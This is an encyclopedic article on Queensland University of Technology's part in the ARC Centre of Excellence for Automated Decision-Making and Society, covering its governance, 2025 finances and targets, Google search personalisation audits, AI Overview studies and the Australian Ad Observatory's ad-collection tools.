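# The QUT Digital Media Research Centre in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

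## How the centre is organised and what QUT does in it

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre that studies how software makes or shapes decisions and how those decisions affect people. It is based at RMIT University in Melbourne and directed by Julian Thomas. Queensland University of Technology (QUT), in Brisbane, is one of eight participating universities. QUT's senior researchers in the centre come largely from the university's Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC), which is older than ADM+S, and much of their work is on search engines, online advertising and the use of AI in media.

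Automated decision-making ranges from fixed rules, such as refusing loans to applicants below a set income, to machine-learning systems that find patterns in past data. In a news app, for example, software may choose and order ten stories from the thousands available that morning, perhaps based on what the reader opened last week. An editor used to make one selection for all readers. *Improving automated decision making*, the 2019 announcement of the centre by ministers Andrews and Tehan, used a narrower definition: machines making decisions "without human involvement". The news app doesn't fit that definition well, because the reader still decides what to open. The centre uses the term more broadly, and ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* includes search engines, personalised news feeds, content moderation and automated advertising among its examples.

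The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research. Its Centres of Excellence are large, fixed-term collaborations in which several universities work on one theme. Many of these centres belong to the natural sciences (dark matter, gravitational waves, synthetic biology), whereas ADM+S brings together media scholars, lawyers, anthropologists and computer scientists. Each member university's group of researchers and staff is called a node. To keep the nodes working together, the centre requires the selection panel or supervisors for every position and scholarship it funds to come from more than one node.

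### Observability and data donation

Personalisation, or showing people different content based on what a system infers about them, makes platforms hard to study. Researchers who open an app see only what it shows them. They can't look up what it showed everyone else, as they could look up an old newspaper in a library.

The centre's researchers call the underlying problem observability, meaning the capacity of outsiders to see and assess what a platform's automated systems do. ADM+S treats this as broader than access to data. For example, a platform could hand over every post its users wrote last year, and outsiders would still not know who saw which post or in what order.

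QUT's researchers have relied most on data donation. Volunteers let researchers collect what a platform shows them. Most platforms let users download a file of their personal data, which a volunteer can pass on. Volunteers can also install a browser plugin that collects material from inside the web browser. The newest tool is a phone app that runs in the background and records images, text and video as they appear on the screen in Facebook, TikTok or Instagram. The Australian Internet Observatory, a national research facility that began as an initiative of the centre, develops these tools.

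An exported file contains only what the platform chose to include, while a screen recording captures what appeared on the person's screen. With either tool, people who volunteer may differ from people who do not, so a thousand donors are not necessarily a representative sample of Australians. A record of what a system displayed is also only indirect evidence of why the system selected it.

### Founding, members and partners

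The government announced its grant on 9 October 2019, according to *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, a notice from the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a German media research institute that joined as a partner. The grant was $31.8 million. Andrews and Tehan put the contribution of the universities and partner organisations at a further $39.3 million "in cash and in-kind support", which makes $71.1 million in all. In-kind support means staff time and other non-cash help that is given a dollar value. QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*, written for the launch on 7 December 2021, refers to grants of up to $71 million over seven years, although more than half of that sum was not a government grant.

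The centre formally began operations on 28 August 2020, more than a year before its launch party. Its seven-year term would end in late August 2027 if counted from that date. The plans for 2026 include what ADM+S calls legacy planning, to keep the research in use after the ARC funding ends.

The number of member universities varies between documents. It is eight in the 2019 announcement, nine in the 2021 launch notice (RMIT and "8 other" universities), and eight again in the 2025 list, which names RMIT, QUT, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. None of these documents explains the ninth, which was most likely Western Sydney University. ADM+S's *Chief Investigators*, a page on the centre's website, still places Heather Horst, one of the leaders of a research program, at Western Sydney, but the 2025 roster has her at the University of Sydney. The numbers would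 fit if Western Sydney joined and left the centre with her.

Partner organisations, the outside bodies formally attached to the centre, went from 22 in 2019 to 20 in 2025. There the explanation is ordinary turnover. The carmaker Volvo was among the contributors in 2019 and now appears only on a looser list of collaborators, while the University of Bristol has recently joined. The full list for 2025 is:

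- **Universities and research institutes:** Cornell Tech, New York University, Data & Society, Digital Asia Hub, Halmstad University, Hans-Bredow-Institut, and the universities of Amsterdam, Birmingham and Bristol.
- **Companies:** Google Australia and the telecommunications company Telstra.
- **Public bodies and services:** the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), Bendigo Health and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner.
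- **Advocacy, consumer and welfare groups:** AlgorithmWatch, the Australian Council of Social Services, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, the Australian Red Cross, the Consumers Health Forum of Australia and the Consumer Policy Research Centre.

Google's place on the list deserves scrutiny because one of QUT's main projects studies search engines, and Google's is the largest. ADM+S publishes only the total cash from its partners, so the accounts don't show how much Google pays, if anything. A figure of 165 "research and outreach partners" also circulates, but it includes organisations with far weaker ties and should not be compared with the 20.

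### Programs, focus areas and projects

The centre organises its research in two ways. One is through four research programs, each covering one part of an automated system. The Data program covers how organisations collect, order and use the information that goes into a system. The Machines program covers design, including how values such as fairness and explanation can work inside a system. The Institutions program covers law, regulation, markets and technical standards, and the People program covers those who build, use and are affected by these systems, as well as the inequalities that affect who benefits.

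Four focus areas cut across the programs: News and Media, Mobilities (transport, energy and migration), Health, and Social Services. Automated decisions are already common in all four. A study of how a news feed ranks stories, for example, would belong to both the Data program and the News and Media focus area. The centre chose these areas partly because governments have long pooled resources in them to manage social risks, so an untested system can damage arrangements people rely on.

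QUT's leadership roles are mostly in the Data program and the News and Media focus area. Jean Burgess, professor of digital media at QUT and the centre's associate director, leads Data with Mark Andrejevic of Monash and Anthony McCosker of Swinburne, and News and Media with James Meese of RMIT. Axel Bruns, a social media researcher, was the QUT academic earlier associated with News and Media. In 2019 the Hans-Bredow-Institut announced that its director would work closely with him in that area on regulation and its effects on the industry. Bruns is still a member of both News and Media and Data.

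In its second phase, the centre organises most of its work through signature projects, large projects that involve several universities. It had twelve in 2025. QUT chief investigators have prominent roles in the Australian Ad Observatory, the Australian Search Experience, which Bruns shares with Mark Sanderson of RMIT, and Generative Authenticity, a project on synthetic media.

Burgess and Thomas co-chair the executive committee, which oversees staffing, membership and budgets, according to ADM+S's *Executive Committee*. Burgess also took over the equity and diversity committee in 2025, when Thomas stepped down from it. Daniel Angus, a QUT professor, chairs the research infrastructure committee, which looks after shared tools and facilities. Five of its eleven members come from QUT, compared with three of sixteen on the executive committee. This larger share seems to reflect QUT's role in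 the centre, as it supplies much of the infrastructure for collecting data.

### The QUT roster

When the centre was announced, QUT named five investigators, all from the DMRC. Burgess, Bruns and the internet governance expert Nicolas Suzor were to be chief investigators, the senior researchers with formal responsibility for part of the programme. Angus and Timothy Graham were to be associate investigators, one rank below. Angus has since become a chief investigator, which gives QUT four of the 22. The centre's website lists the same four from QUT, but two of its names from other universities are different.

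Counting names in the roster that ADM+S published for 2025 gives the following picture.

| Role | At QUT | Whole centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chief investigators | 4 | 22 |
| Associate investigators | 6 | 42 |
| Partner investigators (from outside bodies) | 0 | 12 |
| Research fellows and other research staff | 5 | 34 |
| Students | 16 | 95 |
| Professional staff | 2 | 25 |
| Total members | 33 | 230 |

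QUT therefore has about one in seven of the centre's members, slightly more than the one in eight it would have if the eight universities had equal shares. Its share of the top rank is larger. Ten more people at QUT are affiliates, a looser status that the centre does not include in its total of 230.

The six associate investigators are Graham, Henry Fraser, Kylie Pappalardo, Michelle Riedlinger, Aaron Snoswell and Patrik Wikström. Suzor and Pappalardo work in QUT's law faculty, and Suzor belongs to the Institutions program. Their research shows that the node does more than measure platforms. In 2025 they published an article with Ramon Lobato and Alexa Scarlata on what video-on-demand services cost viewers and the cultural harm of unequal access to film and television online. Pappalardo also co-wrote a fieldwork report on how Australian documentary makers reuse copyright material.

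### Burgess, and three bodies that share people

Burgess's career explains much of how the QUT side is organised. ADM+S's *Jean Burgess* lists her as deputy director of an earlier ARC centre, on creative industries and innovation, from 2011 to 2014. According to QUT's *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess*, she then founded the DMRC and directed it from 2015 to 2020, became associate director of the new national centre and convenor of its QUT node in August 2020, and has also directed the QUT GenAI Lab since 2024. She researches the social effects of digital platforms and methods for studying them. She wrote her latest book, *Everyday Data Cultures* (2022), with three co-authors from other nodes of the centre.

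The Australian Academy of the Humanities, the country's learned society for those fields, also elected Burgess to its council in 2025 (ADM+S, 2025) and as its president in 2026 (QUT, *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess elected President of the Australian Academy*). The historian Stephen Garton has held the presidency since November 2023, and the Academy's *Council* page lists his term as 2023–2026.

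The DMRC, the node and the GenAI Lab are easy to confuse because the same people work in all three. The DMRC is QUT's own research centre for digital media. Angus now directs it, and its four programs cover digital publics, better digital futures, computational communication, and the media industries. Its scope is much wider than that of ADM+S, and two of its program leaders, Amanda Lotz and Michael Dezuanni, are not on the ADM+S roster. The node is QUT's branch of the national centre and is funded by an ARC grant that will end. The GenAI Lab is a small group that works on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

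On paper, the node, the lab and the DMRC overlap. QUT lists the staff of the node and the lab under separate headings on the DMRC's staff page, with Burgess under both. Four people are listed under the lab: Burgess, Snoswell, William He and Kevin Witzenberger. In 2025 those four won a best presentation award at a symposium on responsible AI. ADM+S counts the award among the centre's, though it could equally be credited to the lab. Credit for work done at QUT is often shared in this way, so a count of one body's achievements will usually include some of another's.

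### Money and performance in 2025

The centre received $7.28 million in cash in 2025: $5.48 million from the ARC, $1.16 million from the universities and $0.64 million from the partner organisations. It spent $7.74 million, of which 72 per cent went on salaries and $0.66 million on scholarships, the next largest item. The centre covered the $0.46 million shortfall from the $10.35 million it held at the start of the year, and carried $9.89 million forward. At the 2025 rate of spending, that balance alone would last about fifteen months. More grant money was due and perhaps twenty months of the term remained, so the centre could afford to spend faster.

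In-kind contributions are additional and do not pass through those accounts. ADM+S values them at $4.59 million from the universities and $0.66 million from partners, mostly academics' salaries for the time they give to the centre. Universities and partners contributed about $7.0 million in cash and in kind in 2025, three-quarters of it as staff time and similar help. The $39.3 million they pledged averages $5.6 million a year, so on this evidence they were giving more than they had promised.

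The ADM+S accounts do not break down any of these sums by university, so they do not show QUT's share of the grant. The headcount above is a poor substitute because a chief investigator's time and a doctoral scholarship cost very different amounts.

The centre also reports each year against targets, and in 2025 it met most of them. It produced 125 journal articles, exactly its target, and 51 conference publications against a target of 50. Some targets were too low to be informative. For example, the centre aimed to reach 20 undergraduates through related coursework and reached 1,320.

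The missed targets are more informative. Researchers from different nodes wrote 63 publications together in 2025, against a target of 110 and down from 93 the year before. This fall is especially important because the centre is designed to join universities up. Joint work made up 30 per cent of the centre's 211 publications, including books, chapters and conference papers. That is probably a rise from the previous year's 18 per cent, which was based on a total of 518 publications. ADM+S reports a much larger rise, to 50 per cent, but it gets that figure by dividing the 63 joint publications by the 125 journal articles alone. The centre attributes the change to a shift towards reports, datasets and policy submissions, which is plausible but would not by itself explain why joint work fell so far short of its target.

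The centre appointed no Indigenous pre-doctoral researchers, against a target of three, though it did recruit First Nations researchers and a project manager at other levels. There were 56 postgraduate completions, against a target of 100. ADM+S considers itself on track for 150 by the time it closes, citing its 108 current students. That looks optimistic, because 94 of them would have to finish by then, and 27 only started in 2025, most of them on doctorates that normally take three years or more.

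## Measuring what search engines show different people

The Australian Search Experience tests whether search engines give people different results because of who they are. Axel Bruns of QUT led its first phase and leads the second with Mark Sanderson, who studies information retrieval at RMIT. The worry behind the project is known as the "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. If a search engine identifies one person as conservative and another as progressive, and sends each to sources they already agree with, the same search could give them different facts.

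Researchers had reason to suspect that search engines showed people different results. According to *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), Google introduced personalised results in 2005 and draws on signals such as location and past clicks. An older experiment, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), found significant personalisation for real users of Google and Bing. But its most personalised Google queries included "gap" and "hollister", both clothing chains, while "what is gout" was among the least personalised, so much of the variation may have come from pointing people to nearby shops.

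The Australian team based its design on a German study. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig 2018) analysed results from more than 1,500 volunteers whose browsers used a plugin to search Google automatically before the 2017 federal election. The plugin searched for the names of 16 parties and politicians every four hours for five weeks. AlgorithmWatch, the research and advocacy group that developed the plugin, is a partner in the Australian project.

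### How the first phase collected results

The project opened to the public in late July 2021, after a trial that began in March. QUT's information sheet for volunteers (2021) names Bruns as principal researcher and lists six DMRC colleagues, along with researchers at other universities. The team sought more than 3,000 participants through social media and the press (ADM+S, 2021) and recruited about a third of that number.

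*Assessing the Personalisation of Australian Google News Results* (Bruns, Obeid and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser plugin that collected search results from volunteers' computers. Volunteers installed it in the desktop version of Chrome, Firefox or Edge, gave their consent and answered some demographic questions. Every four hours, if the computer was on and the browser running, the plugin opened a new window, worked through a list of search terms on Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube, and sent the results to a central database. The searches ran in the volunteer's own browser, so Google could respond as it would to that person. The plugin did not collect volunteers' own searches.

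Some earlier studies used artificial accounts that researchers had given invented interests. Bruns and his co-authors considered those studies limited by their small datasets. Real users also have whatever profile Google has built from years of their ordinary searches, which is hard to fake.

According to *The Australian Search Experience to analyse over 350 million search results* (Nickels, 2022), the list covered 48 topics over the year. They ranged from "Tokyo Olympics" to "who should I vote for in the federal election", and included the names of leading politicians and parties, "lockdown", "feminism" and "Critical Race Theory". All four services belong to Google, so the first phase's findings do not cover Bing or DuckDuckGo, although ADM+S describes the findings as applying to "major search engines".

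Accounts of the dataset's size differ widely. ADM+S gives more than 350 million results from over 1,000 participants in 12 months. *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly 42 million results, in 4.85 million donations from nearly 1,000 participants over 10 months. The 2022 paper had already counted nearly 375 million by November 2021. The 42 million may describe a cleaned or narrower dataset, but none of these accounts explains the gap. Even the smallest figure is ample for a few dozen search terms. The number and variety of the volunteers matter more to the finding, because one person's results, however many are collected, don't show what other people see.

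### Comparing two people's results

Suppose Mia in Perth and Tom in Brisbane both search for the prime minister's name, and each gets ten results. Nine results appear on both lists, and each list has one that the other lacks. That makes 11 distinct results, so the overlap is 9/11, or 82 per cent. A score in the low eighties can describe two pages that most people would call the same. If Mia and Tom shared only five results, the overlap would be 5/15, or 33 per cent.

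This simple measure ignores the order of results, which matters because people tend to click near the top. The team's own measure accounts for order. Bruns and colleagues turned each first page of results into a vector (a list of numbers representing the ranking), then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors for each search term on each day. A score of 0 means the lists are entirely dissimilar, and 1 means they have the same results in the same order. If Mia and Tom had the same ten links in different orders, their overlap would be 100 per cent but their cosine score would be below 1.

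For "Scott Morrison", the prime minister at the time, the average score in October 2021 was 0.91. Bruns and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of all daily comparisons between participants scored above 0.90. The average for Morrison dropped on 15 October, when reports of a press conference appeared in an otherwise static list of background pages. It dropped again for several days from 23 October, when Google temporarily showed fewer ordinary links to make room for information boxes. Neither drop suggests that Google was sorting people by identity. The first could have occurred just because the volunteers' computers ran the search at different hours of a busy news day.

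Location accounted for most of the personalisation the team did find. A search for "vaccine" brought up vaccination centres near the searcher, and Nickels reports that some results varied by state. On Google News, however, Meese, Obeid and colleagues (*Examining exposure diversity on Google News in Australia*, 2024) found no personalisation by demographics or geography for 20 keywords on Australian politics and global issues.

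The most direct test of the filter bubble was an analysis by party preference in the 2022 paper. For "Critical Race Theory", supporters of Labor, the Greens and the conservative Coalition got almost the same ranking of news sources. For "COVID", Coalition supporters' results differed somewhat, leaning towards the BBC and the progressive *Guardian*, the opposite of what a filter bubble would produce. Bruns and colleagues presented the party figures as raw and preliminary. Results varied much more by topic than by person. A search for "Uluru Statement", an appeal by Indigenous leaders to Australian lawmakers, brought up the *National Indigenous Times* and university sources that were not prominent in the other two searches.

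Search results can be the same for everyone and still be poor. Meese and colleagues found that a small set of websites dominated the first page, and that American and British outlets were more common for global topics. *Polarisation via Search?* (Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a search engine could recommend the same slanted source to everybody. It notes that Sky News Australia often appears in Australian results, although YouTube temporarily removed its videos for spreading misinformation during the pandemic. A similarity score can't detect this problem, because it would be highest if everyone saw the same bad page.

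### How far the finding reaches

The 2025 paper calls the idea that search engines put users into individual filter bubbles "thoroughly disproven", which is a stronger claim than the project's own data can support. The data show that in 2021 and 2022 Google gave a group of Australian volunteers using desktop computers much the same first page of results for a few dozen generic search terms.

Some demographic groups were under-represented among the volunteers. The team later weighted the data to adjust for this, but weighting can adjust only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. The plugin also did not run on phones or record anything beyond the first page of results.

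The search terms were a more serious limit. Automatic searches ended up in volunteers' search histories, so the researchers decided that they could not ethically run queries about anti-vaccination claims or COVID-19 conspiracies, which are among the topics on which a filter bubble would do most harm. The method may also have made the volunteers look more alike to Google, because it added the same searches to everyone's history up to six times a day. A comment appearing with a 2021 article in Crikey raised the possibility that Google could recognise identical searches as tests. There is no evidence that Google did, but the design offers no obvious way to rule it out.

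Research elsewhere mostly agrees with the Australian finding. In Britain, *Google News and Machine Gatekeepers* found little personalisation when 78 people reported the first five articles for each of four searches. An American study in *Nature*, described in Northeastern University's *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan filter bubble*, points to users' choices rather than Google's algorithm. However, *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, reports tailored results for queries about the Israel–Palestine conflict. The Australian finding therefore looks well supported for generic searches but less certain for searches on bitterly contested topics.

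Google has also changed since 2022. Its conversational AI Mode can now draw on a user's Gmail and photos (Silva, 2026, *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*), and Australians can choose favourite news outlets (Thomson and Hourigan, 2026, *Are Google's 'preferred sources' a good thing for online news?*). According to Angus (2025, *Age verified search. Another misguided restriction or useful protection?*), an Australian safety code has required search engines since December 2025 to assume that anyone not logged in is a minor. Each of these gives two people a new reason to see different things. In November, Bruns restated that the first phase found no filter bubbles, still relying on measurements more than four years old (Bruns, 2026, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, a section of his research blog).

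### From who is searching to what they type

The second phase began in 2024 and built on the first phase's result. If nearly everyone who enters the same search terms gets the same results, differences in what people see are more likely to come from the terms they choose. Bruns and colleagues expected "Scott Morrison achievements" and "Scott Morrison legacy" to give similar results, and "Scott Morrison failures" to give rather different ones. People who ask one-sided questions could therefore get one-sided information even without personalisation.

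Longer queries leave more room for this. In RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?* (2026), Sanderson argues that searching by meaning is replacing the keyword, which has been the main way to find information for some 70 years. Typing "are vaccines harmful?" may reveal much more about a person's views than typing "vaccine".

The team uses people and language models to write many queries on one topic. It runs them from virtual machines (simulated computers), each with a browsing history that suggests a particular kind of person. This method returns to the artificial personas that the first phase avoided. Researchers can now search for conspiracy theories without adding those searches to a volunteer's history, but an invented history may not affect Google as a real one would.

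Realistic search queries are hard to obtain. For *Searching for the Truth?*, a study of weather conspiracies, Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2026) built queries from posts in open online forums. The team also held a hackathon in November 2025, where groups picked a social problem and worked out what the people it affects might search for. Bruns cautions that hackathons tend to attract only people who are already interested.

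ADM+S acknowledges in its 2025 annual report that validating the simulated queries "remains complex". A language model can produce fifty plausible searches that a worried parent might make about vaccines, but the researchers still need to know which ones parents actually type, and how often. Google's search logs would help, but the project works from outside the company. ADM+S adds that the technology keeps changing and that more and more searches come from software rather than people. It planned a validation process and a large user study for 2026. Until the queries have been validated, the simulations provide good evidence of what Google returns for a given wording, but they can't reliably show how many Australians see those results.

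### AI-generated summaries

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links for many searches. The second phase now also covers these summaries, which have produced its most striking results so far.

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at QUT, analysed more than 17,000 pages of Google results from April to June 2025, a period that included a federal election. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview, according to ADM+S's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), although Google had suggested that it would limit the feature for hard news. Summaries for political issues were longer and more structured, often without prominent links to sources in the text, while those for political news were sparser. Google sometimes displayed an unexplained notice that no Overview was available, most often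 for political figures and sensitive topics. The study examined where summaries appear and how Google lays them out, but did not test their accuracy.

Kateryna Kasianenko, a QUT research fellow, has led work on what Google's AI Overviews contain. Her first case was chemtrails, the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) summarises her early results. The ordinary links clustered by theme, whether or not the query supported the theory, and most led to reputable sources. The Overviews usually did not explicitly contradict the theory.

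A later study by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, compared chemtrails with a newer theory, that "15-minute cities" (a planning idea in which daily needs are close to home) are a plot to control residents. It collected results for a week in January 2026. This time, queries such as "15 minute city segregation" produced notably different AI summaries from neutrally worded ones. Most summaries for conspiratorial queries rejected the theory, but often did little more than label it misinformation. For 15-minute cities, 12.5 per cent of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

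The paper suggests that Google has guardrails for chemtrails because researchers criticised it over that theory in 2015, and that it should extend them to newer theories. This is plausible, but two theories and one week of data are limited evidence for a general claim about old and new conspiracy theories. How bad the 12.5 per cent figure is also depends on what counts as false balance. In the example the paper quotes, the Overview attributes the worry about surveillance to "critics". Some readers would consider this fair reporting, while others would think it makes the theory seem respectable.

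### Google as partner and subject

All the results above come from services run by Google, whose Australian arm is one of the centre's partners. Google's contribution does not appear separately in the accounts. ADM+S lists AlgorithmWatch, the Hans-Bredow-Institut and the University of Amsterdam, but not Google, as partners and collaborators on the search project. The acknowledgement in the 2025 conference abstract by Bruns and colleagues mentions ARC funding through the centre but not Google.

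The only visible link between Google and a member of the search team is a 2025 Google Research Scholar Award, which Danula Hettiachchi, an associate investigator on the project, won with Kacper Sokol. The award was for work on AI explanations, not the search audits.

None of this is evidence that Google has influenced the findings. Both phases collect results from outside the company, through volunteers' browsers or the team's own machines. The first phase's conclusion is favourable to Google, but researchers in other countries reached much the same one. In the second phase, Kasianenko and colleagues openly criticise the company, calling for stronger guardrails and citing a Munich court that held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. A Google spokesperson replied that "the vast majority provide accurate information" and that the company uses errors to improve its systems. The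 quoted reply does not address the 12.5 per cent figure. APO's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* lists a submission to the competition regulator's inquiry into search services, co-written by Johanne Trippas, another associate investigator on the project. The submission covered privacy and security risks, among other questions.

The centre could remove much of the remaining doubt by publishing what each partner contributes and mentioning the partnership in every paper about Google.

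## Recording the advertisements that platforms target at people

Google gave most of the search project's volunteers much the same results. Social media ads differ more from person to person because advertisers pay to reach some people and exclude others, so a 22-year-old man in Cairns and his grandmother may see none of the same ads. The Australian Ad Observatory collects ads from volunteers so that researchers can compare what different people receive and look for ads that break the law.

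The ads also disappear. A television ad for an illegal casino would reach regulators and rival companies as well as the public. On Facebook, the casino could show the ad to a few thousand people for two days and leave no public copy. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) says online advertising is hard for outsiders to monitor because the ads are personalised and short-lived.

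### What platforms publish

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a searchable Ad Library that is useful for studying political ads. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) used it to compare how the main political players in the 2022 federal election campaign spread their advertising over time, across regions and among demographic groups.

The library was less useful for studying gambling ads. The Ad Observatory's researchers found advertisers posing as licensed betting companies, but the impostors' ads were hard to find in the library, and many ads from other gambling advertisers had since disappeared from it. A list of ads also can't show that one person received nine betting ads in an evening.

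Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button explains one ad to one user. By collecting these explanations from many volunteers, the project could see which reasons were common. Age and gender came up most, along with location. Interests were third, with 324,868 different labels. Angus and colleagues are concerned that an advertiser could use interests to target people by race or class without naming either. The labels are Facebook's own account of its targeting, which may be incomplete.

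### The first phase and its volunteers

The first phase launched in October 2021. Adults joined by installing a desktop browser plugin and anonymously supplying some demographic details. When they used Facebook, the plugin copied the ads in their feed and sent them to the project. It recorded what people came across in ordinary use, unlike the search plugin, which ran the researchers' own queries. Volunteers could review their ads on a personal dashboard. Software extracted the text in images and recognised logos so that researchers could search the collection by brand or topic.

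Recruitment relied on unpaid publicity. Sign-ups jumped in April and May 2022, when the ABC, one of the centre's partners, linked to the plugin in its election coverage, so the volunteers resembled the ABC's audience. They were better educated and further left than Australians overall, with too many men over 55 and too few women under 45.

Facebook disguises the code of its ads so that ad blockers can't recognise them, which also made them harder for the plugin to recognise. About a third of the people who signed up never donated anything, apparently because Facebook gave them a version of the page that the plugin couldn't read. Changes to the site also reduced collection in July 2022 and left gaps in September and October.

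### Why 172 is the wrong average

ADM+S reports that the first phase, which ended in March 2024, collected 328,107 unique ads from 1,909 participants. Nickels (2024) gives 357,849 ads from more than 2,000 people. According to the technical report, the count had already passed 330,000 by September 2023. These differences are fairly small, but all three totals are easy to misread.

A unique ad counts once however many people see it, so dividing the 328,107 unique ads by the 1,909 people, which gives about 172, doesn't show how many ads each person saw. For example, if two people each see the same 100 ads, the collection holds 100 unique ads. Dividing by two gives 50, half of what either person saw.

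Observations are the better measure, each being one appearance of an ad in one volunteer's feed. In the year to December 2022 the project recorded 728,925 observations of 279,450 distinct ads. Roughly 1,300 people had donated by then, so the average was about 560 observations each. This average describes few of them well, since one volunteer donated 25,788 ads, while 1,052 donated between 1 and 1,000. These figures exclude ads people saw on their phones.

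Some advertisers also reached the same volunteers repeatedly. Ads from the conservation group WWF Australia appeared 2,514 times to 423 volunteers, or about six times each. Those from the clothing company Snag Tights appeared 1,069 times to 98 volunteers, or about eleven times each.

### What the first phase found

For alcohol, the team compiled a list of 263 producers and retailers and searched for their ads. It found 2,624 distinct ads, which volunteers saw 7,568 times over the year. These sightings made up about 1% of all the ads volunteers saw. This is a minimum, because the list did not cover every small seller. The average may also matter less than how the ads were distributed among volunteers. Platforms favour people who are likely to click, which could mean that heavy drinkers see the most alcohol ads. Testing this would also require data on how much each volunteer drinks.

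Ads with green themes were more common, appearing 30,008 times in the same year, about 4 per cent of all observations, even though the team had checked only the larger advertisers. But the researchers counted any reference to the environment, including ads from governments and campaign groups, so the 4 per cent measures how common green language is, and many of the claims may be true.

Gambling ads were harder to count. A first search for words such as "jackpot" and "win" returned 42,693 ads, but charity raffles and even horoscopes use the same language. The most important result was four ads for Bitstarz, an offshore casino that cannot legally operate or advertise in Australia. The ABC reported the finding on national television. It shows that some illegal gambling ads got past Meta's checks, but not how common such ads are.

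Before the 2022 election, the logo software also picked out an ad that carried the logos of three parties but lacked the required disclosures. ABC journalists traced the website behind it to a One Nation candidate. The party then disendorsed the candidate, and the electoral commission investigated.

Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) used the collection to study ads for unhealthy food. They found 1,703 of these ads, from 141 advertisers, in the feeds of 367 people, and concluded that young people, especially men, appeared to be targets. The comparison between young men and women is less reliable than the ad count because the project had too few young women. In general, the first phase was better for recording particular ads than for estimating what different groups of Australians see.

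### Phones and sequences

The second phase (2024 to 2027) moves the collection to phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It also covers the order in which ads appear. ADM+S's *Australian Ad Observatory* describes ads as sequences "tuned" to people's identities and daily rhythms.

Suppose a man receives two betting ads and an offer of home-delivered beer every Friday evening. Each ad might be lawful, yet the combination could harm him if he is trying to stop gambling. To find such patterns, researchers group people by how often they receive certain kinds of ads, at what times and next to which other ads. This method needs long, unbroken records from each person, which the first phase often couldn't supply.

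The new tool is the Mobile Online Advertising Toolkit (MOAT), a phone app that records ads in Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It reportedly also covers YouTube and had more than 400 participants in 2025.

### Third-party ads at the 2025 election

The first large test was the 2025 federal election. The team paid more than 100 people to run MOAT in the weeks before the vote, recruiting in key electorates with help from the Susan McKinnon Foundation. ADM+S's *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (March 2026) reported that participants had collected more than 22,000 ads.

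Few of the ads were political. Shortly before the vote, Angus, Parker and colleagues (2025) put the share at under 2 per cent in *What political ads are Australians seeing online*. The news site The Point (2026) later reported that 3 per cent of the ads were "paid content", which can't be right as worded because all ads are paid. Even if 3 per cent were political, the collection would hold only about 660 political ads, or about six per volunteer.

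Third-party groups, which are neither parties nor candidates, dominated the political advertising. Many presented themselves as grassroots organisations while obscuring who backed them, a practice called astroturfing. The researchers also found scam ads that impersonated people, and misleading claims about the cost of living from both major parties and from third-party groups.

A few hundred ads are enough to show that disguised groups were advertising, but they are a weak basis for estimating each group's share of political ads nationally, especially because the volunteers lived in electorates that campaigns were likely to target. The team partly made up for this with PoliDashboard, an open-source tool that gathers ad library data on spending and reach. The two methods complement each other because the library covers far more ads, while the ads collected from volunteers' phones show what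 particular people received.

The researchers want national laws against misleading political ads, real-time disclosure of who funds third parties, and the same pre-election blackout rules online as on television. They also recommend sustained funding for independent monitoring, such as the Australian Internet Observatory. Angus led the study and is QUT's lead in that facility, so he has an interest in that recommendation. It is still reasonable, because ad libraries alone could not have shown what each volunteer received.

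### Privacy on a volunteer's phone

An app that records a phone's screen could capture private messages, bank details or photographs of friends who never agreed to take part. MOAT's main safeguard is to collect only ads. This depends on the software telling ads from other posts, which the browser plugin often failed to do. On a phone, an error could mean missing an ad or recording something private.

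A run of ads for fertility clinics or debt relief may also suggest a good deal about the person receiving it. Angus and colleagues accept that a combination of anonymous details could sometimes identify a volunteer, and they avoid publishing anything that might.

MOAT records only ads. Angus points out that most political content online is unpaid, so MOAT misses most of what volunteers see about politics. Capturing the unpaid content would mean recording posts by other people, who have not consented.

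### Who led the work

QUT appears to have led the first phase. Burgess was first author of its 2022 background paper. Angus was first author of the technical report, followed by data engineer Abdul Obeid and Burgess, and all three work at QUT. Researchers elsewhere ran many of the case studies. For example, Nicholas Carah and Lauren Hayden of the University of Queensland worked on alcohol, and Christine Parker of the University of Melbourne worked on environmental claims.

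Parker, Carah, Angus, Burgess and Mark Andrejevic of Monash co-lead the second phase. The centre's 2025 annual report lists Parker and Carah first, with Angus and Burgess among the chief investigators. QUT (2026) names Angus as leader of the election study, while the policy library APO credits the study's report to Tina Kang, a research fellow at Monash, and Kate Clark.

### The Australian Internet Observatory

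The search and advertising projects each needed their own collection tools, and the advertising team had to repair its plugin whenever Facebook changed its pages. *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale* (Mamaev, Angus and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should share such tools instead of building them project by project. Its example is the Australian Internet Observatory, which is meant to serve researchers across the country, including those who can't write code.

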